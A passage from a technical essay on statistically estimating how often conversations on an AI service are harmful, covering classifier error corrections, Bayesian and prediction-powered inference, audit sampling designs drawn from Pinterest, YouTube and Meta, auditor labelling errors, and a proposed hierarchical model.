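This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests. Subtracting f removes the flags that would appear even if every conversation were harmless. Dividing by s − f scales up what is left, because the classifier misses some harmful conversations.

Suppose 0.1% of conversations on a service are harmful, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. In a million conversations, it flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The flagged share is 0.58%, nearly six times the misuse rate, and precision is only 14%.

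Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, shows that precision depends only on how common the outcome is and on the ratio s/f:

precision = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/π × f/s)

The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is 160 here. For half the flags to be correct at a misuse rate of 0.1%, the ratio would have to be 999, which means a false positive rate of about 0.08%. Pollanen writes about tools that predict violent crime by people awaiting trial, where a wrong flag can put someone in jail. Low precision is less of a problem for estimating a rate, because an analyst who knows how many flags are false can subtract them without knowing which ones they are.

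### An error of one flag in 2,000

If the true false positive rate were 0.55% instead of 0.5%, the classifier would wrongly flag one more in every 2,000 harmless conversations. The flagged share would be 0.63%, and an analyst who still assumed 0.5% would estimate a misuse rate of 0.16% instead of the true rate of 0.1%. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the true sensitivity were 70% and the analyst assumed 80%, the estimate would be 0.087%.

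The denominator s − f is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. When misuse rises by 1 percentage point, the flagged share rises by J points. Errors in the flagged share, including its standard error, are therefore multiplied by 1/J in the estimated misuse rate. This factor is about 1.3 in this example, where J is 0.795, and would be 5 if J were 0.2. If J were zero, the classifier would flag harmful and harmless conversations equally often, and the flagged share would contain no information about misuse.

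Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the estimate as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + π² × s(1 − s)/m + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f)/r] / J²

Here n is the number of conversations the classifier checked, m is the number of known harmful conversations used to estimate s, and r is the number of known harmless ones used to estimate f. The table shows what each part adds in the example.

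| Quantity | Estimated from | Standard error it adds to the misuse rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Flagged share | 1,000,000 logged conversations | 0.010 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 harmful conversations | 0.005 points |
| False positive rate | 2,000 harmless conversations | 0.198 points |

The corrected misuse rate is 0.1% plus or minus about 0.4 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful for most purposes. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so running the classifier on 10 million conversations instead of 1 million would barely narrow the interval. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) makes the same point about disease surveys, where the interval does not shrink to zero as more people take the test unless the validation samples grow too.

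With 2,000 harmless conversations, the standard error of f is 0.16 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points takes 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.0001², or about 500,000 labelled conversations. The estimated misuse rate would then be 0.1%, plus or minus about 0.03 points.

Medical studies have this problem too. Edwards and colleagues use the example of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The validation study for the test included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about 80% of the variance comes from those 32 women.

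The formula can also produce a negative misuse rate, which is impossible. Among 2,000 harmless conversations, the classifier should wrongly flag about 10, but in roughly three audits out of ten it will wrongly flag 12 or more by chance. The estimated false positive rate is then higher than the flagged share, which makes the estimated misuse rate negative. Replacing a negative estimate with zero, as many analysts do, makes a weak audit look like evidence that nobody misuses the service.

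A stricter flagging threshold can help, even if it lowers J. Suppose the company raises the threshold until sensitivity falls to 40% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. J falls by about half, to 0.40. But if the analyst estimates both error rates from 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless conversations, the standard error they add to the misuse rate also falls by about half, from 0.029 to 0.015 percentage points. J is therefore a poor guide for choosing a classifier or threshold to estimate the misuse rate when misuse is rare.

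### A rate that cannot go below zero

A Bayesian model avoids negative estimates by giving each unknown rate a distribution between 0 and 1. The usual choice for an error rate is a beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) is flat, and an analyst who starts from it and then sees k flags in N labelled conversations ends up with Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1). In the example, with 80 of the 100 harmful conversations and 10 of the 2,000 harmless ones flagged, the model is:

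s ~ Beta(81, 21)

f ~ Beta(11, 1991)

π ~ Beta(1, 1)

number flagged ~ Binomial(n, πs + (1 − π)f)

By a rough calculation, the 95% credible interval for the misuse rate is 0.01% to 0.4%, while the formula gives −0.3% to 0.5%. The Bayesian median is about 0.16%, higher than the formula's estimate of 0.1%, because f cannot be much above the flagged share of 0.58%, and lower values of f imply more misuse.

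With so little evidence, the prior for π matters a lot. A flat prior treats a misuse rate of 50% as being as plausible as one of 0.1%, which is unrealistic. If the analyst instead uses an exponential prior with a mean of 0.1%, the median falls to about 0.07% and the top of the interval to about 0.27%. A company that published either prior's estimates without stating the prior would leave out much of the reason for them. With 500,000 harmless labels, the two priors would give nearly the same answer.

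An antibody survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic is a well-known example of this problem. Researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The test had given two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. After weighting the results to match the county's population, *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) reported a credible interval of 0.09% to 3.51% for the share of people with antibodies. A rerun of the researchers' own method gave 1.74% to 3.88%.

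Most of that difference does not come from using a Bayesian model. Putting the same counts into Edwards and colleagues' variance formula and scaling up by about the same population weighting gives an interval of roughly 0.5% to 4.0%, which is about as wide as Baxter's but slightly higher.

*Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) gives a wider interval for a different reason. Without the population weighting, its interval is 0.3% to 2.4%, against the researchers' 0.7% to 1.8%, mostly because it allows the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) use a hierarchical model for this variation in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. A classifier's false positive rate probably varies between languages and products as well, so estimating a single f from all the harmless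 labels would make the interval for any one segment too narrow.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested the methods on about a million simulated data sets. The Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true prevalence about 95% of the time. Rogan and Gladen's original interval did so much less often, although a later version by Lang and Reiczigel did well. The simulations favoured the Bayesian model somewhat, because they drew the true prevalence from the same flat distribution that the model used as its prior. Very few simulations had a prevalence near 0.1%.

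*When Bayes goes bad* (2026) found that adjusting for many characteristics of the sample in a Bayesian model with weak priors biased the estimated prevalence.

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged share without estimating s and f separately. People label a random sample of conversations, and the analyst calculates how far the flags are off on average. A false flag counts as an error of +1, a missed harmful conversation as −1, and a correct verdict as 0. The estimate is:

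misuse rate = flagged share in all traffic − average error in the labelled sample

In the example, false flags add 0.50 points to the flagged share and missed conversations take away 0.02. The average error is 0.48 points, and 0.58 − 0.48 gives the true rate of 0.1%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance that is equivalent to:

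variance = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − π)²]/k

Here k is the number of labelled conversations and d is the share of conversations on which the flag and the label disagree.

With 2,000 labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Ignoring the flags and counting the harmful conversations in the labelled sample would reduce it to 0.07 points. The flags make the estimate less precise because they are wrong in 0.52% of conversations, while only 0.1% are harmful, so the average error is harder to estimate than the misuse rate itself.

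The Rogan–Gladen estimator does even worse with these labels, with a standard error of about 0.20 points. About one in seven random samples of 2,000 conversations would contain no harmful ones, making it impossible to estimate s. A random sample of about 64,000 labelled conversations, used without a classifier, would give the same precision as Rogan–Gladen with 500,000 labelled harmless ones.

A tuned version called PPI++ gives the flags a weight λ:

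misuse rate = harmful share in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share in all traffic − flagged share in the labelled sample)

If λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI, and if λ is 0, the estimate ignores the flags. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no larger than with human labels alone. The best λ in the example is about 0.14, close to the classifier's precision, so each extra flag in effect counts as that fraction of a harmful conversation.

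Even with this weight, the flags add little. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that PPI reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the prediction and the label. Here R² is 0.11, so the flags reduce the labelling needed by about 11%. The same classifier would have an R² of 0.74 if 10% of conversations were harmful. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends an R² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. By that standard, this classifier is too poor for estimating rare misuse, at least with a simple random sample, even though it is right more than 99% of the time. The flags help much more if auditors sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately.

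PPI's intervals can also be wrong when there are few labels. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, which is a sensible minimum for common outcomes. When only 0.1% of conversations involve misuse, even 2,000 labels can be too few. About two in three samples of that size would contain no harmful conversation that the classifier had missed. The correction and the interval would then not account for missed cases. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which tested a related method that chooses which cases to label, reports "severe undercoverage" on a data set of rare events.

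### Which correction to use between audits

Two 2026 papers compared these corrections and recommended different ones. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI's variance in large samples is never larger than Rogan–Gladen's if the labelled cases are a random sample of the traffic. They also tested both, along with PPI++, on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers. Language models judged the same pairs, and the analysis used the human choices for only a tenth of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++.

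Rogan–Gladen did badly partly because the judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The judges hardly helped the other methods either. Each test used only 41 to 49 human labels, which alone would give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan–Gladen, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f. They show that when the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the new data, Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased, provided s and f are the same in both, but PPI becomes biased. This matters a lot for a company that audits in January and uses the flags to estimate misuse in February.

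If misuse doubles to 0.2% in February and the classifier's error rates don't change, the flagged share rises from 0.58% to 0.66%. With accurate error rates from January, Rogan–Gladen gives 0.20%. Ordinary PPI subtracts January's average error and gives 0.18%. PPI++ gives only 0.11% because, with a weight of 0.14, it counts only a small part of the rise in the flagged share. That weight is best for January, when the labels already show the rate and the flags only refine it, but it is bad for detecting a change.

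The audit labels give the best estimate for the month of an audit, and PPI++ may improve it slightly. Between audits, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, although its estimate of the level of misuse may be very uncertain.

It can estimate changes much more accurately, because an error in the estimate of f almost cancels between months, as a constant bias does in FPET's yearly changes. With a million conversations a month, the 95% interval for the increase of 0.1 points would extend about 0.03 points either way, while the interval for each month's level would be more than ten times as wide. But if f rises by 0.05 points, perhaps because the company has released a new model, misuse will seem to rise by 0.06 points even if it hasn't changed.

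Lee and colleagues also worked out when a judge corrected with Rogan–Gladen gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven language models they tested as judges on Chatbot Arena met that condition, although one did on an easier benchmark. To meet it in the misuse example, the classifier's false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to below about 0.05%.

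### Asking a model judge ten times

If human labels are expensive, a company might ask a language model to judge each conversation several times and use the disagreements to estimate how often it is wrong. Some statistical models can do this without any human labels by treating the true label as unknown and estimating the judge's error rates together with the prevalence of misuse. The standard version assumes that the repeated answers are independent given the true label.

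Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested that assumption at Google. Seven open-weight models judged whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total. People had already labelled all the answers.

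The repeated judgments were strongly correlated. For N judgments whose errors have correlation r, the equivalent number of independent judgments is:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

A judge that mistakes a crime novelist's question for a real plan will probably do so every time. With a correlation of 0.8 between judgments, ten are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. In the half of the test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

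The standard statistical model treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy. When a judge gives the same wrong answer ten times, the model assigns that answer a probability near 1 of being right and estimates a low error rate for the judge. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (equivalent to the false positive rate) missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. It also underestimated the judge's total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in every setting, typically by 31 percentage points.

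Zhang and Martinez's alternative model also estimates the correlation. On the balanced half of the test, 90% of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value, but those intervals were about twelve times as wide. On the harder half, only 57% contained it. Most of the failures there came from judges that accepted incorrect answers at least as often as correct ones. Without human labels, nothing in the data shows when a judge is doing this.

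Giving the model true, human-assigned labels for 10% of the items cut its average error in estimated prevalence from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in settings where J was above zero. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the labelled items had nearly the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the full set, which a small random sample might not. The prevalence in these tests was between 24% and 49%, and a similar error would be many times larger than a misuse rate of 0.1%.

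### Substance misuse in police logs

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, corrected a language model's labels for 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. They wanted to know how many of the logs involved people with problems such as substance misuse. The logs were too sensitive to send to an outside service, so they used a small model on a secure university computer to classify each log five times. People then checked the model's labels on 250 passages.

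The model flagged some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs. After correction, the figure was 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. The model had often confused alcohol with illegal drugs, or treated a single mention of drug use as a sign of a longer-term problem. The reviewers rejected or downgraded 18 of the 34 passages it had marked as strong evidence.

Relins and Birks made the correction by simulation rather than with the Rogan–Gladen formula. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew a new sample, with replacement, from the 250 reviewed passages. They calculated how often passages in that sample with each model label received each human label, then used those probabilities to relabel the whole data set. The spread of the results gave the interval. Like precision, these probabilities depend on how common substance misuse is, so another police force, or the same force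 a few years later, could not safely reuse them.

The interval probably also fails to account for some missed cases. The reviewers checked 166 passages in which the model had found no evidence of substance misuse and found no misses, so a simulation that resamples those passages can never produce one. But even for a random sample, which this was not, finding none in 166 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.8%. Since the model found no evidence in 87% of the logs, misses at that rate would add about 1.6 percentage points to the estimate of 5.0%. If the misuse rate were 0.1%, those 1.6 points would be about 16 times the rate.

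## Choosing which conversations to audit

Missed cases are even harder to measure on an AI service than in the police logs, because the classifier leaves more than 99% of conversations unflagged and nearly all of those are harmless. The accuracy of auditors' estimates of the misuse rate depends heavily on which conversations they read.

### What flagged conversations leave out

Auditing only flagged conversations finds more harmful ones for the same amount of reading. In the running example, about one in seven flagged conversations is harmful, compared with one in 5,000 of the rest. Such an audit measures precision well, and multiplying precision by the flagged share gives the rate of misuse that the classifier caught. But it provides no information about the misuse that the classifier missed.

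A filter can miss most of the content it is meant to catch. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes a keyword filter built for 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly, and 58% of those it removed were toxic, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments.

The share of removed hate speech that Facebook's own systems found before any user did rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Its parent company, Meta, estimates precision by sampling the content it has acted on. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company estimates how much harmful content still gets through by taking a separate sample of everything users view.

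### Adding a sample of unflagged conversations

With random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, the estimate has two parts:

misuse rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. It is only 0.02% in the example, even though the classifier misses 20% of harmful conversations. The company knows from its logs what share of conversations the classifier flagged, so the audit only has to estimate precision and the miss rate.

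Designs of this kind, which apply a cheap test to everyone and an accurate one to a subsample, go back at least to Tenenbein in 1970, according to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The shares in the formula matter because auditors read flagged conversations at a much higher rate than others. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), Tang, Blasingame and colleagues simulated the same design for algorithms that search health records. Treating the reviewed records as a random sample overstated sensitivity by about 13 percentage points on average. Weighting them correctly reduced the error to about half a point.

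If v is precision, u is the miss rate, p is the flagged share, and the auditors label a flagged and b unflagged conversations, then:

variance = p² × v(1 − v)/a + (1 − p)² × u(1 − u)/b

The table applies this to 500 flagged and 5,000 unflagged labels.

| | Share of traffic | Labels | Harmful | Adds to misuse rate (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 0.58% | 500 | 13.8% | 0.08 | 0.009 |
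| Unflagged | 99.42% | 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 5,500 | | 0.10 | 0.022 |

A simple random sample of 5,500 conversations would have a standard error of 0.043 points, and reducing it to 0.022 would take about 21,000 labels. Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately achieves 0.022 with about three-quarters fewer labels. Using the same flags to adjust a simple random sample saved only about 11%.

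More than 80% of the remaining variance comes from unflagged conversations, so labeling more flagged ones would hardly help. The exact split also matters little, since the best one, about 680 flagged and 4,820 unflagged labels, gives almost the same standard error.

### When auditors find no misses

If the auditors label 5,000 unflagged conversations, they should expect to find one that is harmful. It counts as about 200 harmful conversations in the estimate, so finding one instead of none raises the estimated misuse rate by 0.02 percentage points. They will find none about 37% of the time. The formula then gives a rate of 0.08% with a standard error of 0.009 percentage points, so the estimate looks more certain than it would if they had found one.

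If the audit finds no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Total misuse could then be 0.14%, and the classifier's sensitivity could be as low as 57%. Tang and colleagues use a slightly higher limit, about 0.07% here. Meta reports only an upper limit for violations too rare to estimate precisely, and warns that small changes in that limit may not reflect any real change.

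*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) describes an audit of almost this size for toxic conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. A small language model first labeled 124,757 conversations. A second model picked out 1,874 that the first had probably got wrong, and people reviewed those, which brought the total to 946 toxic conversations. The reviewers then checked 4,800 random conversations that the first model had called non-toxic and the second had not picked out. Four were toxic, or 0.083% (95% interval 0.023% to 0.213%).

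Rahman and colleagues conclude that their method misses very few toxic conversations. But 0.083% of all the conversations in that group is about 100 missed cases (interval about 28 to 260), which is a lot compared with 946.

### Splitting the unflagged part by risk

Most classifiers score each conversation and flag those above a threshold, so auditors can also sample more heavily just below it. Suppose a band just below the threshold contains 2% of traffic and 150 of the 200 missed cases. The standard error is smallest when each group's number of labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. That means about 1,030 labels for flagged conversations, 890 for the band and 3,580 for the rest, and the standard error falls from 0.022 to 0.014 points.

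However, the upper limit for the rest gets worse. Auditors would usually find nothing harmful among those 3,580 conversations, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.08%. A company that worries mainly about misuse its classifier cannot detect should put more labels in the low-risk group than this allocation provides.

YouTube uses a version of this method to estimate what share of views go to videos that break its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, describes four groups based on risk score and a fifth for videos without a score. Barnett tested the method on a made-up population with a violation rate of 0.2%. The lowest-risk group had 80% of the views but got about half of the 4,000 daily labels. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample.

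How much labelling this saves depends on how well the scores separate missed cases from harmless ones. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the best design halved the labelling needed, while the worst was no better than random sampling. Tang and colleagues used a pilot sample to decide where to put the remaining labels. This method reduced the error by only about 4% in simulations, even when missed cases were concentrated in the high-risk groups, and did not consistently reduce it on real records of breast cancer patients. Poor scores waste labels but do not bias the estimate, because people still decide which cases are harmful.

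### How Pinterest samples by risk score

Instead of dividing items into groups, a company can give every item its own chance of selection. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, does this every day to measure what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a weight:

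w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the number of views the item got that day and s is its risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and the scores have no effect if γ is 0. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content stays in the sample.

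An item's chance of selection on any one draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. After the draw, a language model labels each selected item against the written policy. The risk score affects which items get a label but plays no part in the label itself. The estimate then undoes the uneven selection by dividing by p:

prevalence = Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p)

The sums run over the sample, and Y is 1 for an item that breaks the policy and 0 otherwise.

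For a misuse rate among conversations, C is always 1. Suppose a million conversations have an average score of 0.01, γ is 1 and ε is negligible. In a sample of 5,500, a harmful conversation with a score of 0.5 counts as about 4 conversations, while one with a score of 0.001 counts as about 1,800. In a simple random sample, each would count as about 182. Finding just one harmful conversation with a score of 0.001 would add 0.18 percentage points to the estimate, nearly twice the true misuse rate.

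A larger ε prevents this. Setting ε to the average score has the same effect as drawing half the sample completely at random, and no conversation can then count as more than about 364.

To find the variance, the analyst calculates a residual for each sampled item:

e = (C/p) × (Y − prevalence)

The variance of the estimate is the variance of these residuals, divided by the number of draws and by the square of the average C/p. A harmful item with a low score has a huge residual, but it affects the calculated variance only if it is in the sample. If such items exist and the sample includes none, the interval will be too narrow, just as it is when auditors find no misses.

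Dobi and colleagues tested the design by taking samples of 10,000 draws from a simulated population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the policy. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sample broke the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, because a few items with extreme weights dominated each estimate.

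Making the scores less informative, as might happen when a safety model becomes outdated, widened the interval by 27% when the deterioration was moderate and 63% when it was severe. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

Real misuse may be harder to estimate than the misuse in the simulation. With the original scores, only about one violating item in 6,000 scores below 0.2. People who misuse an AI service may word their requests to avoid detection, which would make low-scoring misuse much more common. The estimate would still be right on average, but most samples would contain few of these cases and give a figure that is too low.

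Over a year of real use at Pinterest, samples drawn by score contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples drawn by views alone. This shows that the scores find violations, but it doesn't show how much the intervals narrowed. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

### Dividing labels between segments and months

The best allocation depends on each segment's miss rate, which the company must estimate from earlier audits. If an earlier audit found nothing harmful in a segment, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives it no more labels. The company would then never notice if misuse there increased. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to each segment before calculating the allocation. Tang and colleagues give each segment at least two new labels where the budget allows. Two labels are enough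 to calculate a variance but far too few to detect rare misuse.

A language with 1% of traffic might get 50 of the 5,000 unflagged labels. Even if none were harmful, the miss rate in that language could be as high as 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 labels with no harmful cases, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. These labels should come from a random sample of conversations in that language, because the risk scores may be useless if the classifier handles the language badly.

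*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where a language model already predicts human ratings well. This saves the most reviews when the model's reliability varies a lot between groups. But a company only knows where the model is reliable if people have labelled enough cases there, so it can reduce labelling in well-studied groups but still needs people to label cases in new ones.

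The company also has to decide how to spread its labels over the year. If it can label 5,500 conversations, a single audit using all of them has a standard error of 0.022 points. If it splits them into twelve monthly audits of about 458 labels, each audit has a standard error of 0.076 points, and a single miss would add about 0.24 points to that month's estimate. Averaged over the year, the monthly audits are as accurate as the large one, and they cover every season.

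A large yearly audit can give better monthly figures than separate monthly audits if the classifier's error rates are stable. Suppose the company updates its last audit using changes in the flagged share, and changes in the error rates add an independent error each month. The yearly audit then has a smaller average squared error if the standard deviation of that monthly error is below about 0.03 points. A model release that raised the false positive rate by 0.05 points would exceed that, so a company with a yearly audit should run another after any major change to the model or classifier. Fixed costs, such as training auditors, also favour fewer, larger audits.

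YouTube's 4,000 labels a day, or about 364,000 a quarter, gave an estimated violation rate of 0.18% in early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Each day, YouTube divides its labels among the risk groups based on their violation rates over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests considering a shorter window, such as 30 days, because a long average reacts slowly when violations shift from one group to another.

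Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, enough in principle to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. Dobi and colleagues regard their formula for the smallest detectable change as a best case because it assumes that each day's errors are independent. They find that, for many policies, inconsistent labelling and changes in topics cause more daily variation than sampling does.

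### When the auditors are wrong

All of these standard errors leave out auditors' labelling mistakes, which distort the measured rate just as a classifier's mistakes do. If auditors recognise 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful, they will measure a misuse rate of 0.19% when the true rate is 0.1%.

False positives distort the estimate most among unflagged conversations. If auditors wrongly mark one in 1,000 of these as misuse, they will find about five false cases in a sample of 5,000. Each represents about 200 conversations, so the five add 0.1 percentage points to the estimated misuse rate, doubling it. Among flagged conversations, even a 5% false positive rate adds only about 0.025 points.

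Human error rates can easily be this high. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers' labels with expert labels for two policies. Taking a majority vote of three reviewers instead of using a single reviewer lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points for one policy and 1.3 for the other, so the single reviewer's rates must have been at least 1.9% and 1.3%. The test sets probably contained more difficult cases than ordinary traffic, but the false positive rate on ordinary traffic would have to be about a hundred times lower to be small next to a misuse rate of 0.1%.

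For the first policy, the share of violations that individual language models recognised ranged from 14 points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above it. Pinterest usually monitors its labeller's error rates instead of correcting for them, which is reasonable only when false positives are much rarer than violations. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta plans to use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the tools make different mistakes from Meta's reviewers, the reported rate could change even if the content does not.

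Weighting by selection probability does not fix wrong labels. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, simulated risk-based sampling with imperfect moderators and found that it reduced variance but could add considerable bias. Correcting for average error rates may not be enough. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models labelling forum conversations produced a false pattern of escalation after comments that address someone as "you". Correcting for the models' measured error rates did not remove the pattern. To estimate the relevant error rates, experts should relabel a random part of the audit sample and apply the same selection weights.

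Rechecking matters most for unflagged conversations that auditors mark as harmful. In the example, there would be only about six of these, so experts can review them all. This removes false positives but does not find harmful conversations that the auditors missed. To estimate how many were missed, experts should also relabel some of the conversations that auditors called harmless, especially flagged ones, where misuse is common.

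The alternative is to leave the false positives in and subtract their expected number. Suppose experts relabel 4,000 harmless conversations and find that the auditors wrongly marked four as misuse. The auditors' estimated false positive rate is then 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. This uncertainty, together with the noise that false positives add to the audit, raises the total standard error from 0.022 to about 0.07 points.

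Agreement between auditors is a limited check on their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues' two reviewers had a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.78 on conversations that the second model had picked out and 0.98 on the others. But the reviewers saw the language model's verdict and explanation before judging the picked-out conversations. Two reviewers who both defer to the model will agree even when it is wrong, so auditors should label conversations without seeing flags or scores.

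When two reviewers disagree, Meta has a third decide, which produces a label but hides how uncertain that label is. Suppose the auditors all consider 50 of the 500 flagged conversations harmful but disagree about another 40. The flagged part of the misuse rate is 0.06% without the disputed cases and 0.10% with them. That gap is over four times the sampling error of the flagged part, and more labels would not shrink it, so the company should publish both figures until it has clarified its definition of harm.

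## A joint model for misuse rates between audits

An audit gives a company a good estimate of its misuse rate for one month. Until the next audit, the only new evidence is the flagged share, which an analyst has to interpret using error rates from the last audit. Health ministries are in much the same position between surveys, so FPET's structure is a natural starting point.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hierarchical model of AI misuse logs. The model described here combines published methods, most of them from disease surveys, and has not been tested on real traffic.

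### The model written out

Suppose a company divides its traffic into segments, such as languages or products. The process model describes how the misuse rate π in a segment changes from one month to the next:

log-odds of π(this month) = log-odds of π(last month) + shock

shock ~ Normal(0, ω²)

The log-odds of π is log(π/(1 − π)). When misuse is rare, this is almost the same as log π, so a shock of 0.2 raises the rate by about a fifth, whatever its level. This random walk is equally likely to rise or fall. FPET uses a curve because contraceptive use has risen in a similar way in many countries, but no similar pattern is known for misuse.

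The data model for the flags uses the flagged-share formula from the Rogan–Gladen correction, where n is the number of conversations the classifier checked that month:

number flagged ~ Binomial(n, p)

p = πs + (1 − π)f

Each segment has its own sensitivity s and false positive rate f, which come from common distributions:

log-odds of s ~ Normal(μₛ, τₛ²)

log-odds of f ~ Normal(μ_f, τ_f²)

The model estimates the centres (μ) and spreads (τ) from all the segments together.

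Audits enter through separate samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. If auditors label a flagged and b unflagged conversations:

harmful among the flagged labels ~ Binomial(a, πs/p)

harmful among the unflagged labels ~ Binomial(b, π(1 − s)/(1 − p))

The first probability is the classifier's precision and the second is its miss rate.

In an audit month, each segment has three observed shares (flagged, harmful among flagged labels, and harmful among unflagged labels) and three unknowns (π, s and f). In the running example, the shares are 0.58%, 13.8% and 0.02%. The only solution is a misuse rate π of 0.1%, a sensitivity s of 80% and a false positive rate f of 0.5%.

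This design estimates f surprisingly well. The company knows the flagged share and most flags are false, so labeling 500 flagged conversations gives f a standard error of about 0.011 percentage points. An analyst who estimated f from randomly chosen harmless conversations would need about 400,000 of them to do as well. Sensitivity is far less certain, with a standard error of about 16 points, because auditors expect to find only one missed case among 5,000 unflagged conversations.

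The model also needs a prior for the first month's misuse rate. Zhang and Martinez gave the log-odds of prevalence a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, which covers prevalences from about 5% to 95%. That suited their test sets, but a misuse rate of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9, which is 4.6 standard deviations below that prior's mean. With a mean of −7 and the same standard deviation, the prior would cover about 0.005% to 1.7%.

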